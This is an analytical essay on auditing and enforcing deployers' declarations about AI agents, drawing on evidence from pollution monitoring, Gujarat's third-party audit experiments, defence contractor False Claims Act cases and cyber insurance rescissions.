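An air pollution monitor's readings are measurements, not declarations like a deployer's, but people nearby can change what it measures if they know when it will run. Many US monitoring sites have sampled fine particles only one day in six, on dates that EPA published in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to see what happened on the other five days at 1,193 of these sites.

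The air contained 1.6% more particle pollution on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. The gap was more than 7% after a month in which a county's pollution had exceeded the annual limit, while counties far below the limit had no detectable gap. There was no gap around sites that sampled every day, and the gap disappeared at sites whose monitors had been retired. Weather and traffic are unlikely to explain these results, because they would have to follow a six-day cycle that ended when monitoring did.

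Factories would have found it hard to coordinate pollution cuts on monitored days by themselves, so Zou looked for signs that local governments helped. These governments were 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning, which asks residents to drive less and save energy, on days when the monitor was due to run. The pollution gap between monitored and unmonitored days came mainly from cleaner air on monitored days, since pollution on the other days was close to what it would have been anyway.

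An announced audit of an agent would probably mislead in the same way, especially for deployers near a tier boundary. An agent's permissions are also much easier to change than a factory's output. The wholesaler could withdraw the agent's access to the ledger the day before an audit, pass, and restore the access the day after.

One answer is to make audits a surprise. After the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found that pollution rose when some monitors were off, EPA agreed to restrict who receives the schedule and to screen for suspicious sites using other measurements. Another answer, which air monitors don't allow, is to audit the past. If deployers must keep logs and a history of permission changes for a year, the auditor can announce the date of the visit and then ask for 20 days chosen at random from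 the previous twelve months, because the wholesaler can't go back and supervise those days better.

It could still lose the records. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether air monitors tended to shut down on days when local governments expected high pollution. A monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on such days. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, they found clusters that behaved similarly in 14 metropolitan areas. The EPA Office of Inspector General found about 4% more fine-particle pollution when daily monitoring sites were offline, although it said its results didn't show malicious behaviour at any particular site.

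An auditor of agents should therefore check when logs are missing as well as what they contain. A log that fails on random days suggests bad software. If it fails on the days when customers complained most about refunds, the auditor has good reason to look further, and the scheme could count a day with no log as a day without supervision.

### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

An audit is useful only if the auditor reports what they find. The best evidence on how to ensure this comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit an independent environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the state regulator.

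Under the system's rules, auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years running, and could lose their licence for a false report. But plants could shop around for an auditor. A typical plant paid about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about $800 to carry out. At the typical price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

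Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants. They randomly chose about half to operate under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
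- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also took readings at a sample of these plants without telling their auditors in advance. Their readings of airborne particles from boilers show how inaccurate the reports under the old system were.

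| Particle reading under the old system | Auditors reported | Engineers found |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Just below it (75% to 100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |
| Further below | 20% | 22% |

Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit. The engineers didn't find this bunching, as they would have if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply. Someone making up a reading has good reason to pick a figure slightly below the limit, since it passes without looking too good. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings.

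The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more pollution at plants under the new rules, so better auditors can't explain the change. Some bunching remained, with 39% of particle readings under the new rules falling just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from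 an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its actions over readings above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of those over readings below 1.5 times the limit.

Because the new rules came as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would win business despite occasional rechecks. If auditors were paid more but not rechecked, they would keep inventing figures. Auditors' reported readings rose abruptly when the bonus began, which is some separate evidence that it had an effect, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing.

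Gujarat's regulator adopted the main changes. According to 3ie, which supported the study, a revised audit scheme from January 2015 provided for random allocation, fixed fees and rechecks by academic experts.

An agent scheme could look for the same bunching just below the high tier. If deployers gave 60% of payment agents a 2 for action authority, and random audits found that only 15% deserved it, the authority would know which question was getting false answers. It could then rewrite that question and send more auditors to the deployers who had answered "2".

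Rechecking auditors is also more effective than auditing deployers, because each auditor writes many reports. Suppose an assessor examines 15 agents a year and approves five that it should have failed. If each report has a 20% chance of being rechecked, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the five false reports will be. A deployer with one agent and a 3% chance of an audit faces a much smaller risk. The assessor may also lose its whole business if caught, whereas the deployer loses only a fine and the money it saved by not complying.

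### Why extra inspections did little

The same researchers ran a second experiment in Gujarat at the same time, using the regulator's own inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that the regulator doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random. These plants complied only slightly more than the others.

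The likely reason is that the additional visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. The random visits found fewer extreme violators, which were the plants the regulator punished severely. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear, even if it was inspected twice as often.

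Duflo and colleagues used the results to simulate other ways of assigning inspections. They estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have, even though the regulator had poor information on pollution. They conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

Accurate audits only partly worked in Gujarat. Like extra inspections, they didn't significantly raise the share of readings within the limit. In both experiments, plants seem to have responded to the chance of a serious penalty, which depended on how far over the limit they were. If an authority audits agents but ignores every one-point understatement, deployers will learn that they can safely understate by one point, which can make a difference of a whole tier under ARC.

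An agent authority would also start with less knowledge than Gujarat's regulator, which had years of readings from the plants, so its early guesses about which deployers lie could easily be wrong. It would make sense to choose most audits at random in the first year, then target more of them as the authority learned which answers tended to be false. Some should stay random so that the authority can still estimate the overall share of false declarations. If 100 of 300 yearly audits are random, it can estimate that share to within about six percentage points. It can't get that estimate from the other 200, because it picked those deployers for looking suspicious.

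### A spot audit of the refund agent

Suppose the wholesaler has scored its agent's action authority as 2 and declared that an employee approves every refund above $500. An audit could go as follows.

1. **Draw the agent.** The authority picks the wholesaler's entry from its register and records whether it did so at random or because of a suspicion.
2. **Secure the records.** On the day the audit begins, the authority orders the wholesaler to keep all logs and to leave the agent's settings alone. The auditor gets an account that can read the system but not change it.
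3. **Pull the permissions and configuration.** The auditor exports the list of the agent's tools, what each of its credentials allows, the refund limit, and every change to these in the past year. If a software company hosts the agent, the export should come from that company.
4. **Sample the logs.** The auditor picks refunds from random dates and traces each one to the agent's log and to any approval.
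5. **Compare.** The auditor marks each answer on the declaration as true, false or impossible to verify.
6. **Reclassify.** The authority recalculates the tier from the corrected answers and sets a deadline for the missing controls.

The third step would probably settle the wholesaler's case within a day. The agent's credentials let it post refunds to the ledger without approval, so its action authority is a 3 and it belongs in the high tier. The authority should be able to assign the new tier before investigating whether the employee who filled in the form lied or misread the question.

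In the fourth step, the auditor should draw the sample from the finance system's payments, because a sample from the agent's own log would miss any refund the log had left out. The formula at the start of this section also works for refunds. If 5% of large refunds went out without approval, a random sample of 59 large refunds has a 95% chance of including at least one unapproved refund.

Assessors often disagree about answers that call for judgment, such as the blast radius, so the authority would do better to limit findings of falsehood to facts recorded in the configuration and logs. The wholesaler may control those records too, so some schemes grade evidence by who produced it.

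The auditor needs a legal or contractual right to all of this, agreed before the agent goes live. The logs contain customers' complaints and account details, so the auditor may have to work on the wholesaler's premises or use copies with the names removed. The audit also needs someone who understands cloud permissions and someone who knows how refunds normally work, because an unusual ledger entry may be innocent.

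As a rough estimate, two such people might need five working days each, including the written report. At $1,500 per person per day, that comes to $15,000, and the wholesaler's own staff might spend another $5,000 worth of time helping them. A programme of 300 audits a year would then need about 15 full-time auditors and cost $6 million, or $600 for each of 10,000 registered deployers. An agent with dozens of tools, or one that directs other agents, would take much longer to audit. Checking more days of logs should add relatively little work, since most of the work is getting access and understanding the system. Air monitoring is similar in that sampling every day cost only about twice as much per site as sampling every sixth day, according to the EPA figures that Zou cites.

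### Agents missing from the register

Auditors select agents from a register, so random audits can never reach an agent that nobody registered. Suppose 10,000 deployers register and 10% of their declarations are false, while another 2,000 deployers run high-risk agents without registering. The audits would show 10% of deployers breaking the rules, but the true figure is 3,000 of all 12,000 deployers, or 25%.

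More audits could lead more deployers to avoid registering. If registered deployers face a 20% chance of an audit and unregistered ones face none, a deployer with something to hide has a stronger reason not to register.

Something similar happened in Gujarat, where about 30% of the plants in the audit experiment submitted no report in a given year. Some had closed or considered themselves exempt, but others took the risk of not reporting. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old system, the plants that didn't report included especially dirty ones. They therefore measured emissions at all the plants they could reach, including those that hadn't reported.

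An agent authority needs a second list to check against its register, which deployers fill in themselves. It could ask model providers and cloud companies which customers run software that calls payment tools, and compare the names with the register. It could also draw a few hundred companies at random from the ordinary business register and ask each whether it uses an agent, with a penalty for a false "no". Most would have nothing to declare, so this would be an expensive way to catch offenders, but it would show roughly how many agents are missing from the authority's register.

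Better still, registration could be a condition of something the deployer needs. If a bank accepted automated payment instructions only from agents with a registration number, the wholesaler would have to register its agent or hide from its bank that software was giving the instructions.

### Who would assess AI systems

In the United States, several groups want outsiders to assess AI, but they disagree about who the outsiders should be. In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, surveyed proposals from industry, state laws, federal bills and executive action. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes several kinds:

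- independent audits of particular uses of AI;
- a market of assessors, often called independent verification organisations, that certify models against specific claims or requirements;
- a single independent or semi-independent body that carries out tests;
- a government body that assesses and approves systems before release;
- outside assessors who work inside AI companies.

Many of these proposals concern the models that AI companies develop, and an authority would learn little from them about the wholesaler's refund limit. But the choice between them matters for agent declarations too. A market where companies choose their own verification organisation would create much the same incentives as Gujarat's old system. A single body, or a market where someone else assigns the assessors, would be closer to the reformed one. Assessors who work inside a company would see the most, but they could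 come to share its point of view. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests.

The Center for Democracy and Technology supports outside assessment in principle but worries about how governments will design it. It warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites New York City's hiring law, which it says seems to have been too narrow to change what employers did. A certificate from a weak assessment could leave the wholesaler's customers worse off than no certificate, because they might stop asking questions.

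The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) doubts that assessors have good enough tools, because evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to and people disagree about which risks matter. This is a strong objection to certifying that a model is safe. It has less force against a spot audit that checks whether a credential can post to a ledger, because two competent people would agree on the answer. However, an audit this narrow can't show whether the agent will behave well.

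Cost is the most common practical worry, particularly for small deployers. In Gujarat the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues put the benefits at about $7,300, though they call their estimate tentative and leave out some of the costs of reducing pollution. No comparable estimate exists for auditing agents, and the benefits would depend on how much harm the audits prevented. If audits are random, most deployers avoid one in any given year. A levy on all deployers would spread the cost and, as in Gujarat, stop them from paying their auditors directly.

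Companies may also object that auditors would see trade secrets and learn how to attack their systems. The second concern is serious, because a list of an agent's credentials and permissions would be very useful to a thief. An auditor can reduce the danger by inspecting the list on the company's own machines and taking away only the findings. Auditors also don't need to see the language model's inner workings, which the wholesaler wouldn't have anyway. If a deployer still refuses access, the scheme could place its agent in the high tier until the deployer agrees, so that it gains nothing by refusing.

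Assessors may still become too friendly with the companies they assess, as card merchants' scanning companies may have done. Random assignment and rechecks greatly reduced this problem in Gujarat, but the experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues caution that the engineers who did the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors. An assessor also needs more time to learn a complicated agent than to test a smokestack, so assigning a new one every year would waste much of the fee. The researchers suggest longer assignments for complex work such as financial auditing. A three-year term would suit many agents, provided that the authority chose the assessor each time and kept sending someone else to repeat part of the work.

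## Liability and insurance for false declarations

An authority that audits 300 of 10,000 deployers a year leaves 97% of them unchecked. Employees, customers and insurers sometimes know things the auditors don't. The law can give them a reason to act on what they know by making a deployer pay for the harm its agent causes or for signing a false declaration.

Suppose thieves trick the refund agent into revealing restaurants' account records, then use those records to send convincing fake invoices. The restaurants could sue the wholesaler for their losses whether its declaration was true, false or missing. But the wholesaler is liable for a false declaration as soon as it signs one, even if no thief ever contacts the agent.

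Liability for harm can make a deployer fix dangers that no form covers. But the wholesaler may go years without a theft, and a restaurant that pays a fake invoice may never learn where the thieves got its details. Liability for a false statement avoids both problems, though it works best for questions of fact, such as what the agent's credentials allow. Liability for harm works better for forecasts, such as the blast radius.

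### When the deployer can't pay

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) studied firms that can cause more harm than they can pay for. A firm with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 judgment the same as a $30,000 one, because it can't lose more than it has.

Suppose a leak of account records would cost the restaurants $10 million. Proper controls would cost the wholesaler $200,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a leak from 5% to 1%. The controls are worth buying, since they reduce the expected harm by $400,000 a year. But if the wholesaler has only $1 million, they reduce what it can expect to pay by only $40,000 a year, so it won't buy them.

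The wholesaler's decision also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, and the wholesaler would buy the controls only if it had more than $5 million in assets. Under a negligence rule, a careful firm pays nothing, so buying the controls removes the entire 5% risk of losing its assets, and $4 million is enough. Shavell likewise finds that inability to pay is less of a problem under negligence, although courts must be able to tell whether the firm was careful.

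These figures assume that the restaurants always trace the leak. If they trace one leak in four, the controls save a company with $10 million only $100,000 a year under strict liability, or $125,000 under negligence, so even that company would do better to skip them.

A penalty for the false statement can be much smaller than the harm, so more firms can afford to pay it. But as calculated earlier, a fine can deter a wholesaler with $1 million from a lie that would gain it $200,000 only if the chance of detection is above 16.7%.

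Requiring proof of knowledge weakens this second kind of liability further, because it gives a company a reason not to find out.

### Defence contractors that scored themselves

American defence contractors keep sensitive military information on their own networks. Their contracts require them to protect it by following NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Since late 2020, many have also had to assess themselves and post a score in a Pentagon database.

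A contractor starts with 110 points. For each requirement it hasn't met, it deducts five points if the gap could let an attacker exploit the network or steal data on a large scale, three if the effect would be specific and confined, and one if it would be limited or indirect. The possible deductions total 313, so the lowest possible score is −203.

This form of declaration is better than most because an assessor can recalculate the score from the same list, and a contractor can admit to gaps without failing outright. But for years hardly anyone recalculated the scores. In 2019 the Pentagon's Inspector General audited a group of contractors and found that they did not consistently use required protections such as multi-factor authentication and strong passwords. In 2023 the Inspector General reviewed five audits from the previous five years and reported that contracting officials had also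 failed to verify compliance.

The government's main legal tool against false scores is the False Claims Act, which Congress passed during the Civil War to punish suppliers who cheated the army. A company that knowingly submits a false claim for government money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government doesn't have to prove intent to defraud. A company therefore has little to gain by choosing not to check whether its score is accurate.

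Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers, usually 15% to 25% if the government takes over the case. Many who sue are employees, who can see facts that outsiders can't.

Self-assessed scores can be far from the truth. The Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* reports that MORSECORP, a contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, posted a self-assessed score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142.

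| | Score | Points deducted, out of 313 |
|---|---|---|
| MORSE's own assessment | 104 | 6 |
| The consultant's assessment | −142 | 252 |

Differences of judgment can't plausibly explain a gap of 246 points. Each unmet requirement lowers the score by at most five points, so the consultant must have found at least 51 of the 110 unmet, while MORSE's own score meant that at most six were. MORSE also admitted that until January 2021 it had no consolidated written security plan for each of its systems, so it's hard to see what a careful self-assessment could have been based on.

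MORSE didn't correct its score until June 2023, eleven months after the consultant's report and three months after the government served it with a subpoena. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million. *Government Contractor Settles FCA Case Over Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Violations* (Ridgway, Simon and colleagues, 2025) explains that payments to MORSE depended partly on compliance with defence acquisition rules, so its security failing made its claims for payment false.

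The facts that MORSE admitted do not involve stolen data, so the Army might have had no case if it could have sued only for harm.

Jack Walbran, a defence contracts lawyer quoted in Defense and Munitions, says that MORSE scored itself inaccurately to obtain contracts. The admitted facts show that the score was wrong and that MORSE took a long time to correct it, but they do not establish its motive. The delay may have been easier to prove than a lie in 2021, because the consultant's report established a date by which MORSE knew its score was wrong. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) calls the settlement the first under the False Claims Act to be based on a contractor's failure to update its own score after an outsider found a lower one.

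A contractor would be taking a risk by concluding that hiring the consultant was the mistake, because under the Act's definition of knowledge, a company that posts 104 without checking may be reckless. Agent schemes could copy the duty to correct a score and set a deadline for doing so. If a test in March shows that the wholesaler's employee approves most of the planted bad refunds, the wholesaler should have to correct its January declaration without waiting until the following January.

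### What the whistleblower added

Kevin Berich, MORSE's head of security, sued the company, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. He received $851,000, or 18.5% of the settlement. Berich already worked at MORSE, while a random audit might have taken decades to reach it.

A reward raises the chance of detection most when several people know the truth. If an engineer at the wholesaler scored the refund agent's action authority at 3 and a manager changed it to 2, the manager has to worry for years that the engineer will report the change. If the company's owner filled in the form alone, the reward changes nothing. Rewards also attract weak claims, and may tempt an employee to let the damages grow before suing instead of raising the problem at work.

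The deterrent effect of triple damages depends on how a court measures the government's loss. Suppose a contractor saves $200,000 by leaving out controls on a $2 million contract. If the court counts only that saving as the loss, the contractor would owe $600,000, and lying would be profitable on average unless the chance of being caught was above one in three. If the court treats the whole contract as worthless, the contractor would owe $6 million, and a chance above one in 30 would be enough to make lying unprofitable.

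The Act offers little to contractors that confess. A court may reduce the damages from triple to double if the contractor reports the violation within 30 days of learning of it and cooperates. A contractor that stays quiet pays triple only if caught, so on these terms confessing is cheaper on average only if the chance of being caught is above two in three. Prosecutors can agree to more generous settlements, but a contractor can't be sure of getting one when it decides whether to confess.

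There have also been few cases. MORSE's settlement was the ninth under the civil cyber-fraud initiative that the Justice Department announced in 2021, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). The two largest settlements were for about $11 million each. In one, the health insurer Centene and its subsidiary Health Net denied the allegations but paid $11,253,400 in February 2025 over a different federal security standard, according to Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program*.

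In September 2025 the Georgia Tech Research Corporation agreed to pay $875,000 to settle government allegations that Georgia Tech had posted a cybersecurity score of 98 for a campus-wide system that didn't exist, while a laboratory doing the defence work lacked basic antivirus software. Deployers of AI agents could likewise describe the vendor's standard configuration instead of their own. A declaration should therefore identify the particular agent by its credentials and settings.

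Nine settlements in about four years is few for an industry where tens of thousands of contractors hold sensitive information. The cases show that a false score can be expensive, but not what share of scores is false, because whistleblowers and prosecutors don't choose companies at random.

The False Claims Act also protects only public money. It would apply to the refund agent if, for example, the wholesaler sold ovens to army bases under a contract that required a true declaration. Restaurants would have to rely on contract law or ordinary fraud law, which offer no triple damages and no reward for the engineer. A scheme could fill part of this gap by paying its own rewards out of fines.

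### Why the Pentagon added outside assessors

The Pentagon responded to unreliable self-assessment with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which requires a company to prove its security before it wins a contract. The rule that created the programme cites the Inspector General's 2019 audit as one reason for it.

The programme didn't abolish self-assessment. It sorts contracts by the information involved.

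| Level | Information | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information that isn't public | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled information, mostly outside the defence categories | The contractor, every three years |
| 2 | Controlled information in the defence categories | An accredited outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | The most sensitive controlled information | The government, every three years, after an outside assessment |

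The Pentagon expected about 63% of affected companies to need only Level 1 and about 35% to need an outside assessor at Level 2. Only about 2% would assess themselves at Level 2, where scores like MORSE's would have continued. The Pentagon estimated that Level 2 would cost a small company about $105,000 with an outside assessor and $37,000 without one.

The requirements began to appear in new contracts on 10 November 2025, at first mostly as self-assessments. Under the rule, the second phase starts on 10 November 2026, when Level 2 contracts generally begin to require the outside certificate, and the phase-in ends in November 2028. It's too early to tell whether certified companies are more secure.

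Two features would suit an agent scheme. First, the customer decides which level a contract needs, based on information the customer itself supplies, so a contractor can't get a lighter check by describing its own network as low-risk, the way the wholesaler can by scoring its agent at 2. Second, a senior official at each company must affirm every year that it still complies, even if an outsider did the assessment. Each affirmation is a new statement that can create liability under the False Claims Act between assessments, when controls tend to lapse.

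A company that isn't fully compliant can still get a conditional Level 2 status if it scores at least 88, has none of the more serious gaps and fixes the rest within 180 days. A company that honestly reports a 95 can therefore still qualify, which makes it less tempting to claim 110.

The programme's weak point is that contractors choose and pay their Level 2 assessors. The assessors need accreditation, but that may not be enough, since Gujarat's auditors also needed it before the reforms.

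### The software form that became optional

The federal government tried a lighter approach for the software it buys. Under a 2022 policy, agencies had to obtain a form in which the software's producer attested that it followed secure development practices, such as protecting its build systems and checking for known vulnerabilities. The chief executive or someone else with authority to bind the company signed it. A producer that couldn't attest to a practice could submit a plan for fixing the gap. Producers could also submit an outside assessment instead of the form.

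In January 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget withdrew the government-wide requirement, which it considered burdensome and unproven. Each agency now decides what assurance to ask for and can keep using the form.

The criticism had some merit. A consultant can recalculate a defence contractor's score of 104, but the software form asked producers to agree with broad statements about how their whole company worked, and agencies didn't routinely check those statements. Two producers with very different security could both have signed in good faith.

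However, a signature is easy to collect and can help prove a case years later. The government could have kept the form and asked for facts, such as the date of the last vulnerability scan. Agencies that drop the form will have to rely on whatever their contracts require.

### An insurance application is also a declaration

When the wholesaler applies for insurance, it describes its controls to a company that will lose money if the description is wrong. In principle, insurance solves the problem of the firm that can't pay, because the insurer covers the full $10 million harm and sets the premium according to the risk.

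Suppose the wholesaler's lender requires this cover, and the insurer charges a premium equal to the expected loss. The controls cost $200,000 and cut the premium from $500,000 to $100,000, so buying them saves the wholesaler money, even though it has only $1 million to lose. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care in this way when insurers can observe how careful a firm is.

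When insurers can't observe a firm's controls, every firm pays the same premium and the controls save it nothing. Insurance can then make firms less careful, partly because they no longer bear the loss and partly because paying the premium leaves them with less to lose. Shavell concludes that it may be better to require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets than to require insurance. Either requirement can shut out a small firm whose activity is worth more than the harm it risks.

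If insurance is voluntary, the firms that most need it have the least reason to buy it. Without insurance, the wholesaler can expect to lose only $50,000 a year, so most of any premium would cover losses that the restaurants would otherwise bear.

All of this depends on what the insurer can see, which is often just an application form. If the wholesaler falsely declares that it has the controls, it pays $100,000 instead of the $300,000 it would pay if it were honest. The insurer's main response to a false application is to rescind the policy, treating it as if it had never existed.

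In 2022 the insurer Travelers did this to International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. ICS had 150 employees, according to Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*. Travelers had asked about multi-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. The company's president signed an attestation about it in March, and the policy began on 4 April.

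Attackers hit ICS with ransomware in May, apparently for the second time in two years, according to Reed Smith (2022), which puts the policy at $1 million. Browne Jacobson explains that the insurer, Travelers, investigated and alleged that ICS had used multi-factor authentication on its firewall but not on its server or other systems. Travelers denied the claim and sued in July, telling the court that it wouldn't have issued the policy if it had known this, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022).

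By late August the two sides had agreed to rescind the policy from its inception, so the court never decided whether ICS had lied, misunderstood the question or believed that protecting the firewall was enough. Under Illinois law, an insurer can rescind a policy over an innocent mistake if the mistake materially affected the risk.

Insurance Journal (2022) reports that under the agreement, "no insurance coverage shall be available to any person or entity". That includes anyone with a claim against ICS. If the wholesaler's insurer did the same after a leak, the restaurants would lose their protection because of a form they had never seen, leaving them with $10 million of losses and a claim on a company with $1 million.

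Rescission also punishes poor companies too lightly. If the insurer voided the policy after every leak, a wholesaler that lied would pay the $100,000 premium and face a 5% chance of losing its $1 million, for an expected cost of $150,000, compared with $300,000 if it told the truth. Rescission would deter the lie only if the wholesaler had more than about $4 million to lose.

Lawton (2022), in *Cyber Insurers Clamp Down on Clients' Self-Attestations*, thought the ICS case might change how underwriters treat self-attestation. But an insurer that can rescind a policy has less reason to check the applicant's answers before selling it. It can collect premiums from everyone and examine the answers of only those companies that make a large claim. Like the card brands, which usually penalise a merchant only after a breach, it discovers false answers too late to prevent the harm.

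British law is more lenient about mistakes. Under the Insurance Act 2015, an insurer can void a business policy and keep the premium if the misstatement was deliberate or reckless. If the misstatement was careless and the insurer would have charged more had it known the truth, the insurer reduces the payout in proportion. A wholesaler that carelessly paid $100,000 for cover that should have cost $500,000 would get 20% of its claim, so the restaurants would share $2 million from the insurer instead of nothing.

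Motor insurance offers a better model for victims. In Britain, an insurer generally has to pay the people a driver injures even if the driver lied on the application, and can then try to recover the money from the driver. If agent insurance worked this way, the insurer could lose money on any lie it missed, so it would have good reason to test an applicant's agent before insuring it. The cost of testing would raise premiums.

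### How insurers treat agents

An insurer can also refuse to cover AI at all. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. If the wholesaler's insurer adds the broadest exclusion to its general liability policy, the policy won't pay for injuries or damage arising from generative AI, even if the application was truthful.

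An exclusion leaves victims as exposed as rescission does, but the wholesaler can find out about it in advance, and so can a lender or customer that asks to see the policy. Exclusions also remove an incentive to be honest, because a company that can't get cover has no premium to reduce.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, ties insurance cover to testing. It developed AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that addresses security, safety, reliability and other risks. To get a certificate, a company needs technical tests of the agent, repeated at least every quarter, and an outside audit of its controls. Insurers can then base their terms on test results instead of answers on a form.

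An insurer that will pay for failures has a stronger reason to want accurate tests than a scanning service that only sells certificates. That incentive weakens if the business that runs the standard earns fees when companies pass, while other insurers bear most of the losses. A vendor's certificate also covers only the vendor's product, so an insurer can't learn from it that the wholesaler later raised the refund limit to $5,000.

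Insurers also have little history to work from. They can use decades of claims to estimate how often warehouses burn down, but agents are new and change every few months. Until claims accumulate, a discount for a certified agent reflects the insurer's opinion that the certificate reduces losses.

### Who answers for an agent in Britain

Liability can deter a deployer only if the deployer expects to be held liable instead of the vendor or the model's provider. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) described who pays when an agent harms consumers as a question still wide open in June 2026.

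British regulators are applying existing laws to AI agents without waiting for a new one. On 30 October 2026, the four members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which oversee competition, finance, data protection and communications, published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*. It sets out to explain how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers, and how the four regulators will work together as these agents spread.

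Under the Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for what its agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

For a refund agent, one of the guidance's examples, someone with suitable experience should regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers and check that its decisions reflect customers' legal rights. A business that doesn't check whether its supplier trained the agent properly may break the law, so ignorance is a poor defence. Consumer law mostly doesn't protect the wholesaler's customers, which are restaurants, but a shop that sold mixers to the public would have to comply with it.

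The CMA also treats advertising as a kind of declaration. When Meta launched its personal agent Muse in the UK on 24 November 2026, CMA (2026) said that companies must present an agent consistently with how it works in practice, and that the terms and conditions must match the marketing and shouldn't surprise customers about who is responsible if something goes wrong. Meta changed its terms after discussions with the CMA, which plans to review how Muse functions now that people are using it. The regulator can therefore compare the company's description with the running product without waiting for a victim to come forward.

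Oversight still depends on companies talking to regulators and on regulators having time to look. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the four regulators set out what they expect of firms bringing agents to market. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes their complaint that engagement "has not been consistently early or open". Meta's launch was prominent enough to get weeks of attention, but a shop that connects a refund agent to its accounts probably won't get any until customers complain.

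### Safe harbours for firms that attest

A safe harbour reduces the liability of a firm that follows a recognised standard. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if they had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a framework such as NIST's. A Texas law on AI, in force since January 2026, gives companies a defence if they discover a violation through their own testing or substantially comply with NIST's framework for managing AI risk.

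The best argument for safe harbours is that companies can otherwise lose money by being honest, as seems to have happened to those that warned investors about weak accounting controls. A defence based on a company's own testing makes the test results useful to the company as well as to people who might sue it. With such a defence, a small business also knows how much care is enough, which it wouldn't know from a general duty to be careful.

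Standards go out of date, though, and a company that is safe from lawsuits has little reason to do more than its standard requires. People harmed by a compliant company may get no compensation. And if a signature alone is enough to claim the protection, the safe harbour makes lying more profitable. A false declaration that saves the wholesaler $200,000 on controls would also free it from an expected $50,000 in liability, so at a 5% chance of detection, the fine needed to deter the lie would rise from $3.8 million to $4.75 million.

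Ohio avoids the worst of this by making the company prove in court that its programme met the standard. A signed form doesn't prove that, so a company that lied gets no protection if the other side examines its records. Smaller victims may not be able to afford that examination, and some will settle or give up when they see the certificate.

A narrower safe harbour, modelled on EPA's Audit Policy, would waive the fine if the wholesaler itself found, reported and corrected a wrong declaration. Anyone the agent had already harmed could still recover their losses.

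## Checking a declaration against the running agent

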